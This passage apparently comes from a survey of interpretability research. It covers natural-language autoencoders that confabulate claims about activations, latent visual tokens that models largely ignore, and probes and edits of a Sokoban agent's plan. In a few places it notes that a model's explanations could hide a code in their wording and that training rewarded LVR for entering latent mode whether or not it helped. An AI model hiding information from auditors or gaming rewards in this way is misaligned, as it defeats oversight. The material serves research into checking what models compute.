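The rabbit explanation also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured them by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in each explanation and check them against the original text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage from Korean historical records, an explanation could identify the subject correctly and still name a source that the passage didn't mention.

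Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and check important findings with other methods. Both rules come from checking claims about the text, which anyone can do. Nobody has shown that they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, and a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token.

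*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge counted the claims in the explanations that the source text contradicted or didn't support. Another saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Correct continuation chosen |
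|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can therefore contain enough information to predict what comes next even when the text supports few of its claims. For a text giving a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but gave three wrong names. The figures somewhat overstate how often claims are false, because a claim the text doesn't support can still accurately describe something the model inferred or expected.

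Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference, but neither saw the decline in false claims that one would expect if better reconstruction meant more truthful sentences.

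### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

Training rewards a claim in the explanation for moving the reconstructor's vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for Korean royal history and one for legal disputes, and its value is (3, 1). (This toy example leaves out the scaling to length 1.) From the explanation "a dispute in Korean history", the reconstructor produces (2, 1), a squared error of 1. Adding "the text names King Jungjong" changes the result to (2.8, 1) and reduces the error to 0.04. Training rewards the addition even if the text names no king, because mentioning one brings the number for Korean royal history closer to 3.

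An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this account. They deleted individual claims from explanations and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, it worsened most when they deleted true claims, and more when they deleted false claims related to the subject than when they deleted unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim.

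Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state and explaining what it does. They imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, a researcher could delete the second part, or replace it with a false purpose that barely changes the reconstructed vector, and the reconstruction score would hardly change. Only a causal intervention could show whether the model is softening bad news.

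*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, by Zhang and Turner, describes a more extreme test, in which the summaries used in the warm start of an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B were replaced with entirely implausible statements. This autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that began with plausible statements, although 99.3% of what it wrote was still implausible. The two networks can evidently settle on almost any set of descriptions, so ordinary explanations get much of their plausibility from the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start.

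Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction favours true explanations over false ones. For each activation, the reconstructor turned competing explanations into vectors, and the test selected the one closest to the activation. It selected the correct explanation over explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent explanation with one claim made false, it selected the correct one only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

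A weakness of the test is that it treats the autoencoder's own explanation as true. Such explanations often contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false texts. Even so, this was an easy version of the task, because the added falsehoods were about the conversation itself and the reconstructor had access to the real activation, which a person reading the explanation doesn't have.

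### Changing what training rewards

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly for the last 50 steps of training. A judge model compared each explanation with the text, raising the reward for true claims and lowering it for false ones. This substantially improved accuracy without harming most other abilities. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward doesn't correct claims about the model's reasoning.

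Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because squared error can fail to reward informative explanations. They give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that correctly narrows this to "left or right" doesn't reduce the error, because the average of left and right is zero, which was already the reconstructor's best guess. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy could have come from either "left" or "up", the explanation helps rule out "up". On Gemma 3 12B, the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported fell from 77.8% with the standard method to 60.8%, and the explanations were about as useful for prediction.

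Longer training can also remove useful information from the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems without writing any steps, then checked whether the explanation of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as using remainders. Such mentions were more common early in training than later, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that describing the technique may help rebuild the activation less than describing other features of the text.

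Explanations can still reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B was better at judging a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language from explanations of its activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the advantage may be small when a model can already give that information in its answers.

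Bazzani and Mossing also adapted the hint test for chains of thought. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then a final question with a wrong option marked. If the model answered the final question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked it again, and a judge had to predict from the explanation whether the answer would change. The scores didn't improve after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the hint caused the answer, even from a perfect description of an activation.

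## Visual thoughts, and whether they can be turned into pictures

Sentences suit some activations better than others. An autoencoder can say that a model is about to rhyme with "rabbit", but a route through a maze is easier to draw than to describe. Some models that answer questions about images have latent thoughts that are meant to hold visual content of this kind, so a picture seems the obvious way to decode them. (CoLT takes images too, but its latent thoughts stand for written reasoning.)

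A vision-language model cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adapts these vectors so that its language model can process them alongside the vectors for words. Since the language model already receives images in this form, researchers have tried training it to produce similar vectors itself. These latent thoughts, usually called latent visual tokens, sit between the words of the model's response. The model generates them the way Coconut does. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that each one can therefore depend on the image, the question and the latent tokens before it, but not on the answer text, which comes later.

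### Mirage and its helper images

In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a model of this type, Mirage, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Its training starts from helper images, which show what a person might picture while solving the problem. For a navigation task, the helper image is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. For a jigsaw, it is the picture with one candidate piece placed beside it. A larger model then writes a chain of reasoning with the helper image in the middle.

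Training has two stages:

1. The model converts the helper image into patch vectors, and averaging reduces these to four. Where the image belongs in the chain, the model learns to produce those four vectors. It also learns to write the text before and after them. The loss is the visual loss plus 0.1 times the text loss, and the visual loss falls as the model's vectors point more nearly in the same direction as the targets.
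2. The researchers drop the visual loss. The model now generates its own four vectors and learns only from errors in the text. Corrections still pass back through the vectors, so they can change in whatever way improves the words that follow.

On the route-planning task, the first stage alone gave 21% accuracy, the second alone 52%, and both together 58%. A model trained on the same reasoning without the latent tokens reached 47%. But a model trained to answer without written reasoning did better than all of these, at 72%, and adding latent tokens raised this to 76%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the synthetic reasoning contained mistakes, and that tasks that depend mostly on perception may gain little from written steps.

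After the second stage, nothing forces the tokens to resemble a helper image. To see whether they still did, Yang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions alongside image and word vectors. The tokens formed a small cloud just outside the image cluster and far from the words. This suggests that they are more like image vectors than word vectors, but it can't show which picture they encode, if any.

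Another of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. A fine-tuned model got nearly every problem right when they gave it the real helper image as input. If Mirage's tokens carried the same information in a form the model could use, Mirage should have scored almost as well, but it scored far lower on route planning.

### Two other ways to train visual tokens

Helper images take a lot of work to make. *Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by using part of the original image. Each training example has a box around the region that matters for the question, and the model, LVR, must reproduce the vectors of the patches inside the box before it answers. The loss is the average squared distance between its hidden states and those vectors, added to the usual text loss. A stage of reinforcement learning follows, with no constraint on what the latent tokens contain.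 It gives one reward for a correct answer and another for any response that includes the markers for latent mode, so the model learns to enter latent mode whether or not the tokens help. On MMVP, a test of visual detail, LVR scored 71.7%, compared with 66.7% for its base model.

In *Monet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that averaging patch vectors distorts fine detail, and that a model trained on text loss can memorise the next words without putting anything useful in its latent tokens. Their training method forces image information through those tokens. A teacher model reads a chain of reasoning that includes extra images, such as enlarged crops. A student model reads the same chain, but only its latent tokens can attend to the extra images, so its words get the images' content only through those tokens. The student learns to match the teacher's hidden states at words that state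 an important observation, and corrections pass only through the latent tokens. Finally, a fresh copy of the model learns to produce these latent tokens without the extra images. Cutting the tokens off from the images during training lowered accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, from 82.2% to 73.3%. This shows that the training method matters, but not that the finished model uses its latent tokens when it answers.

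### Drawing the latents

None of these three systems has a decoder that turns the tokens into pictures, but *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds one. It also attaches a "vision head" to an existing model, either Gemma 3 12B or Qwen2.5-VL 7B. After each block of moves through a maze, the head produces a full set of image vectors for a map of the route so far, which the model takes as input before continuing. The head is trained to match the vectors that the model's own image encoder produces for the correct map, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

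The sketch decoder trains separately on Quick, Draw!, a collection of 50 million simple drawings in 345 categories. For each drawing, the process is:

1. The vision-language model's image encoder turns the drawing into vectors.
2. A transformer converts these vectors into the code of a second network, a variational autoencoder, which already knows how to compress images and rebuild them.
3. The autoencoder's fixed decoder turns this code into pixels.
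4. Training adjusts the transformer to reduce three errors: the difference between the pixels and the original drawing, with extra weight on the pen strokes, the difference between the predicted code and the autoencoder's own code for the drawing, and the difference between the two sets of patch vectors.

This decoder is easier to check than most that write prose, because a researcher can encode a known picture, decode it and compare the two. It reproduced the structure of mazes that were not in its training data, with some loss of fine lines and colour. Its training also did not involve the model's reasoning, so it could not have learned which routes usually solve a maze.

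The researchers tested the system on 500 mazes of up to 5 × 5 squares.

| Model | Correct moves, text only | Correct moves, with sketches | Sketches show a valid route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.0% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6% | 53.0% | 66.6% |

About 99% of the sketches kept the walls, start and goal in the right places. The researchers take the last column as a sign that drawing supports reasoning, but it also shows that the picture and the answer can disagree. Qwen's sketches showed a valid route in 66.6% of mazes and its written moves were right in 53.0%, so in at least 13.6% of mazes it drew a valid route but gave the wrong moves. After longer training, the two rates came within a percentage point of each other, but the sketch and the moves could still disagree on individual mazes. In some failed sketches, the path cut through a wall or jumped to a distant square.

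The system automatically inserts the marker for drawing after each block of moves, so the model doesn't choose when to draw, and each sketch records moves it has already written. The sketch could still help with the next block by showing where the agent now stands. *Latent Sketchpad* compares runs with and without sketches and finds small differences. After longer training, Qwen scored slightly lower with sketches. When Gemma's training left out slightly distorted versions of the maps, it scored only 54.2% with sketches, well below its text-only score. This is an indirect sign that the model does use the sketches, but leaving out those maps changed the training as well as the sketches.

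The researchers didn't test whether changing a sketch's latents would change the model's next moves. If they swapped in latents that showed the agent at a different junction, a model that relied on the sketch should give moves that fit that junction.

GPT-4o had the largest relative gain, rising from 8.6% to 12.4% when it received finished drawings as ordinary images. However, the system drew a map only when all of GPT-4o's moves so far were correct, so receiving a drawing was itself a sign that those moves were correct, whatever the drawing showed.

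### Nearly the same tokens for every question

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) is the most thorough criticism of latent visual tokens. It treats the tokens as the middle link in a chain from input to answer. If the model reasons through its tokens, changing the input should change the tokens, and changing the tokens should change the answer.

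For the first link, they gave Monet and LVR 100 questions from five benchmarks, on subjects including street scenes, tables and printed text, and gave Mirage the navigation problems it was built for. They compared the tokens at the same position across questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The tokens were nearly alike even when the questions came from different tasks, and they grew more alike as the model produced more of them. Within a single answer, LVR's tokens converged by the second step and Monet's by about the fifth, while Mirage's were hard to tell apart throughout. Vectors for words and image patches varied much more.

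Highly similar tokens can still carry different information. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet a model could use the sign of the second number to choose between left and right. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore tested the second link by overwriting the tokens. In Monet, they replaced all the tokens, for every question, with the same vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

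They tried more kinds of replacement on Mirage, both after its first training stage and after its second:

| Latent tokens | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| One fixed vector | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Own tokens plus noise | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Noise only | 64.5% | 76.2% |
| Values close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

The researchers gave the noise the same average and spread as real tokens so that it wouldn't be too unfamiliar to the model. The only large drop came when values close to zero made the second-stage model repeat itself. That model evidently needs values of roughly normal size in those positions, but they can be noise.

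In a third test, Li, Chen and colleagues examined what the tokens contain. They collected Monet's tokens for questions from V\* and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same objects. If a token held an image of a sign, for example, it should help with a question about the sign's colour as well as one about its position. Given the tokens and no image, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the wording of the question alone. With the image, it got 76.7% right. This is the weakest of the three tests, because 30 questions is a small set and Monet had never had to answer from tokens alone. A probe trained on the tokens might find information that Monet can't use. But the overwriting results show that whatever the tokens contain makes almost no difference to accuracy on these benchmarks.

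### What a decoded picture would show

Suppose someone trained a sketch decoder for Mirage on pairs of latent tokens and helper images. If the tokens barely differ from one map to the next, they contain little information about which route to draw. The decoder might then draw a blurred average of the routes in its training data. If the decoder also received the map, it might work out a sensible route without relying on the tokens. That would be more misleading, because the picture would look just like a plan made by Mirage.

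A perfect decoder would mislead in another way. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced Mirage's tokens with noise, Mirage answered about as well as before. The decoder would draw static from the noise. If it drew a clear route from the original tokens, an observer would naturally take the route as the reason for the answer, although the answer hardly depended on it.

Latent Sketchpad avoids part of this problem. Its sketches reproduce the walls of each maze, so its latents must encode the layout and differ from maze to maze. It is still unclear whether the model uses them.

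### Why models ignore their tokens

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) extended the overwriting test to four models: LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own LanteRn. They overwrote the latent tokens with tokens from an unrelated image, zeros or noise. They also had the models skip latent mode, which removes the extra computation as well as the content. On two benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that kept its accuracy within 2 points of the original.

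Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models ignore their own tokens only because those tokens are poor. They supplied the tokens that the models should have produced, computed from the correct region of the image, but these barely helped either. For example, LVR rose from 73% to 77% with the supplied tokens, but reached 78% when it skipped latent mode.

They blame the training data. If the correct tokens are a compressed copy of a region that the model already receives in full, it doesn't need to learn to read them. They tested this by training LanteRn in three ways. The first used ordinary data. The second hid the relevant region of the input image, so that only the tokens could supply it. The third used a puzzle with Tetris-like shapes, in which the model is shown a shape before and after a rotation and must pick the result of rotating another shape the same way. There the correct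 tokens came from a picture of the rotation, which the model couldn't copy from the input.

| Tokens the model received | Ordinary data | Region hidden | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct image | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| The model's own | – | – | 33% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Placeholders, in training and use | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The last two columns show that a model can learn to depend on visual tokens when they contain something it needs. But on the rotation puzzle, where guessing gives 25%, the model couldn't produce useful tokens itself. The tokens it produced had an average similarity of 0.98 to one another and were nearly always closer to its tokens for other puzzles than to the correct ones. A picture decoded from the correct tokens would help explain the model's answers on this puzzle, but those tokens aren't available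 in ordinary use.

If the content of latent tokens doesn't matter, something else must explain why models that use them often beat their base models. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. When the researchers kept only the markers that begin and end latent mode, 78% to 100% of the gain remained in several settings. The model's attention also covered a narrower part of the image at the latent positions than it did during the answer. The markers may cue the model to focus its attention, which could raise accuracy without storing a picture.

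### Attempts to make the tokens matter

Some later systems do lose accuracy when researchers disturb their tokens. In *UniVLR* (2026), which uses latent tokens and no written reasoning, setting the tokens to zero lowered accuracy on one part of a benchmark from 58.8% to 53.2%. This drop is hard to interpret, because zeros can disrupt a model even if it doesn't use the tokens' content. In experiments by Viveiros and colleagues, one version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% with zeros, but scored 78% when it skipped the tokens. UniVLR's second test is more convincing because it keeps the values realistic. It replaced all the later tokens with copies of the first, which lowered accuracy on another part of the benchmark from 78.8% to 73.0%. The content of the later tokens therefore seems to help, though the model still answers most questions correctly without it.

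*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) reports progress on the first link, between input and tokens. Its tokens respond to the parts of the image that matter for the question, and tokens far apart in the sequence are less alike than neighbouring ones, so they haven't all collapsed into one vector. These measurements don't test whether the answer depends on the tokens. *VideoLVR* (2026) builds its tokens from regions in different frames of a video and reports, based on interventions, that its model benefits from the information in them. It relies on synthetic labels for which regions matter.

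These results show that latent visual tokens can affect an answer. They don't contradict Li, Chen and colleagues, whose title says "not yet" and who blame current training methods. A decoder for one of the newer systems would have more information to decode than one for Mirage. The decoder's designers would still need to confirm by intervention that the model uses what the pictures show.

### Imagining in words

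Li, Chen and colleagues also built an alternative, CapImagine, which describes imagined changes in text. They replaced each extra image in Monet's training data with a caption describing what an enlarged crop reveals or what added marks or lines bring out. After removing faulty examples, they had about 17,000 of the original 125,000 left.

CapImagine scored 85.9% on V\* and 54.8% on a benchmark of real-world scenes, compared with 83.3% and 46.9% for Monet. Retraining Monet on the same 17,000 examples didn't close the gap. But much of CapImagine's improvement over the base model came from cleaner data. When the researchers replaced the captions with a single placeholder token, the model still scored 82.7% on V\*, compared with 76.4% for the base model. On one of the high-resolution benchmarks, it scored 74.1% with or without captions.

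To test whether CapImagine uses its captions, researchers had another model rewrite them so that they led to a wrong conclusion, then let CapImagine finish the answer. Accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, so the text can control the answer. But this isn't a fair comparison with the tests on latent tokens, which mostly removed information. A model that had reached its answer from the image alone might still change it to match a false argument inserted into its reasoning. Deleting the captions, or swapping in accurate captions of an unrelated image, would be closer to the tests on Monet.

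In June 2026, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Without Images*, found a way to train this kind of imagination without example captions. Their model writes where in the picture it would look and what it would see there. The images in question are absent only when the model is in use, since training relies on enlarged crops:

1. The student sees the original image and question and writes its own imagined observations and an answer.
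2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same starting model, reads the student's text with the crops and the correct answer in front of it.
3. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token, *q*ₜ, with the teacher's, *p*ₜ, and moves the student towards the teacher.

loss = average over *t* of KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)

If the student is about to write that a sign reads "STOP" but the crop shows "SHOP", the teacher should give "STOP" a low probability, which makes the student less likely to write it. The method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks from 70.4% to 76.7%. It also ran 1.5 to 2.7 times faster than systems that crop the image as they reason.

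A reader can follow such a trace without a decoder and check each observation against the part of the image it names, which makes the trace easier to verify than most written reasoning. But a true observation may still not affect the answer. The teacher also has access to the correct answer, so its guidance may favour descriptions that lead to that answer over descriptions of what the crop shows. Cai and colleagues found that training made the model attend more to the regions that matter. This is encouraging, but attention is weaker evidence than changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

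### Models that draw as they reason

Some models generate actual images between their reasoning steps and use them as input to the next step. These images don't need decoding, because an observer can look at the same images the model uses.

Accuracy varies a great deal. Yang and colleagues trained two such models, Anole and MVoT, on the 1,000 examples they used for Mirage, and the models solved 1% and 11% of the route-planning problems. They point out that MVoT's developers had used nearly seven times as many examples and reported better results. In the maze tests for *Latent Sketchpad*, a third model, Liquid, solved 63.8% of mazes when trained to draw as well as write, up from 38.2%, a far larger gain than the one from latent sketches. However, Liquid sometimes changed the walls as it drew, so its picture could show a clear route through a maze that differed from the one it was given.

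A model can also fail to use a visible picture. When Wang and colleagues gave Monet's base model accurate extra images in the middle of its reasoning, it predicted the observations that followed almost no better than without them. It began to use the images only after training on examples that contained them. Even Liquid's large gain could partly come from learning to draw mazes during training, rather than from using its drawings afterwards.

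Testing this is simpler than testing a latent token, because a researcher can edit the picture directly. Moving the agent's marker to another junction should change the next move to one that fits the new position. Changing the picture's style but not its layout should leave the moves the same. If the moves did change, the model might be storing information in details that a person wouldn't notice, much as an autoencoder's explanations could contain a code hidden in their wording. *Latent Sketchpad* already makes suitable copies for its training by passing a map through the encoder and sketch decoder up to three times, which alters the map's appearance but keeps the walls and the route.

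## A Sokoban agent's plan drawn on the game board

The models that drew sketches to work through mazes sometimes drew one route and wrote the moves for another, and nobody edited a sketch to test whether the moves would change to match. Researchers have run that kind of test on a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network never learned any language, and its plan is easiest to read as arrows on the game board.

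In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. A careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent gets stuck, so researchers use the game to study planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned Sokoban by trial and error, with a small penalty for every move, one point for each box on a target and ten for finishing a level. It had no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead. The board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs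 through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million moves of practice, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

Earlier DRC networks solved more levels when researchers made them wait before acting. This suggests planning, though a large stock of learned habits might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for evidence that it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result.

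### Two arrows for each square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two facts about each square:

- the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

For example, on a three-by-three board surrounded by walls, the agent starts at A1, the only box is at B2 and the target is C3. One solution is down, right, up, right, down. The second move pushes the box from B2 to C2, and the last pushes it from C2 to C3.

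| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | agent ↑ | agent → |
| 2 | agent ↓ | agent →, box → | agent ↓, box ↓ |
| 3 | | | (target) |

The agent's arrow on B1 points up because the agent arrives there from B2. Squares without arrows have the value "never". A reader can recover all five moves by following the agent's arrows from A1. This doesn't always work when the agent crosses a square twice, because the map shows only the next visit.

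To get the correct arrows for training, Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 levels and recorded what it did. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's arrows from the network's memory of that square. A probe gives each possible value a score:

score for value *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the network's memory of the square and *w*ₖ is the probe's weights for that value. As an invented example that leaves out left and up, suppose the memory of B2 had only two numbers, (1.2, 1), and the box probe's weights were (1, 0) for right, (0, 1) for down and (−1, −1) for never. The scores would be 1.2, 1 and −2.2, so the map would show the box moving right. The real probe has 32 weights for each of the five values, 160 in total, and applies the same weights to every square.

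Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. F1 is high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and raises few false alarms, and macro F1 is the average over the five values. A probe that always answered "never" would score at most 0.2. They compared their probes with baseline probes that saw the board itself instead of the network's memory. These are the macro F1 scores, averaged from the published results for each value, with the best layer shown for the network:

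| Prediction | Memory, one square | Board, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's arrow | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's arrow | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares improves the baseline a lot and the memory probe only a little, so the network seems to store each arrow at the square it belongs to. The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it uses at most nine squares, while the network's memory of a square can draw on the whole board. A network with the same design but random weights would have been a harder comparison. Bush and colleagues came close to this when they retrained the probes on earlier versions of the network and found that scores rose early in the network's training, as it learned to play.

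They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. Probes with access to a whole layer's memory predicted the agent's action one to ten moves ahead only slightly better than the baseline. The network's plan is therefore much easier to read as a map than as a list.

### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues drew the arrows after each tick on levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. Trails of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they met. In one level, the first trail took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced that trail. In another level, trails from two boxes led to the same target. Only one of those boxes could be pushed anywhere else, and the network then redirected its trail to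 a different target.

These pictures are selected examples, but another experiment shows that extra time improves the maps in general. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the arrows became steadily more accurate. They also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three waiting moves to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. In the levels they illustrated, a trail grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the arrow for the bad first push changed when the trail reached the entrance.

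The arrows count as accurate if they match what the agent later does. A route that the network plans and then drops therefore counts as an error, even if the probe decodes it correctly. Bush and colleagues suspect that many of the errors in their maps are such intermediate plans, since nearly all the errors disappear later in the level.

The network sometimes takes extra time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and noticed that it often walks in circles before a push it can't undo. The decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Their box probe also predicted pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

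The maps also show where the network's planning fails. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the arrows rerouted around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed only in some levels. In levels with no agent on the board, the maps still showed routes from boxes to targets, but the routes sometimes vanished later, and Bush and colleagues can't explain why.

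### Writing in a different route

The nine-square board has a second solution that is just as short: right, down, left, down, right. It pushes the box down to B3 and then right to the target. To steer the network towards it, a researcher can add the probe's weights for "down" to the memory of B2:

new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ = (1.2, 1) + (0, 1) = (1.2, 2)

The score for "down" rises to 2, above the 1.2 for "right", so the arrow on the map changes to point down. If the network uses this part of its memory to plan, the agent should now push the box down. The researcher can also add the weights for "never" at C2 to discourage the original route.

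Bush and colleagues tested both kinds of edit on levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. The routes were for the agent to walk in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random |
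|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits made the agent take the long route surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their success also varied widely between random vectors. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked. Maps drawn after the edits showed the new route, so the edits seem to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

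Edits can also improve the agent's play. Without waiting moves, the agent solved none of another 200 levels with a corridor it should not block. Writing in the arrow that a longer search would have produced let it solve some.

In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues changed arrows one square at a time on difficult levels from the standard collection. Edits with the box probe had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average, and edits with the agent probe only 7.1%. Some edits failed because the network tends to avoid pushes that would obviously ruin the level. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three other directions, the rates rose to 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe. If they stopped editing partway through a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

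### The circuits behind the arrows

A probe can show what the plan is, but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the network's weights. Each layer's memory consists of 32 grids, called channels, with one number per square. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box right. A researcher can read these channels without a probe.

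Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. When the same was done to only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, the share still fell by 41.3%.

The plan takes shape in four steps:

1. The network activates plan channels on squares near boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy this activity to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. Some work forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets.
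3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a trail and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. Where trails in different directions compete for a square, each suppresses the others, and the strongest wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step on a level with the same choice as the nine-square board, where a box can go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appeared at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. They tested the third step by making the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

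The earlier study had tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing several plans, because it found neither simultaneous plans nor a way of choosing between them. The circuits represent several plans at once and choose between them, at least when the plans are competing routes for one box.

They also explain that the network usually takes the shortest route because a short trail takes fewer ticks to connect. When the researchers started it with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. A map of the arrows would show which route it chose, but someone who saw only the map would probably assume that the network had compared the routes' lengths.

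The kernels also explain why the network fails on large boards. If each copy keeps 90% of the signal, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% remains after 20 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans fade this way on boards larger than those the network had trained on. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve a 25 × 25 zigzag level, where before it had managed only 15 × 15.

The team also claims that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. For boxes, the evidence is thin. Direct edits to the channels changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, and both figures have margins of error above 2 points. For the agent's own path, the gap is large, at 53.2% compared with 20.7%. The researchers explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't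 pushing a box. This may be why Bush and colleagues had so much success with agent edits, since their levels required a long walk before any pushing.

The same circuits appeared in four more networks that the team trained from different random starting points. But 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another.

### A board in Othello and a future in chess

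The activations of the earlier Othello network also yielded a picture of the board, although that network, unlike the Sokoban agent, was never shown a board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, and it learned to produce legal ones. Non-linear probes could read the position from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. This left some doubt about how much of the board the more powerful non-linear probes had computed themselves rather than read from the network.

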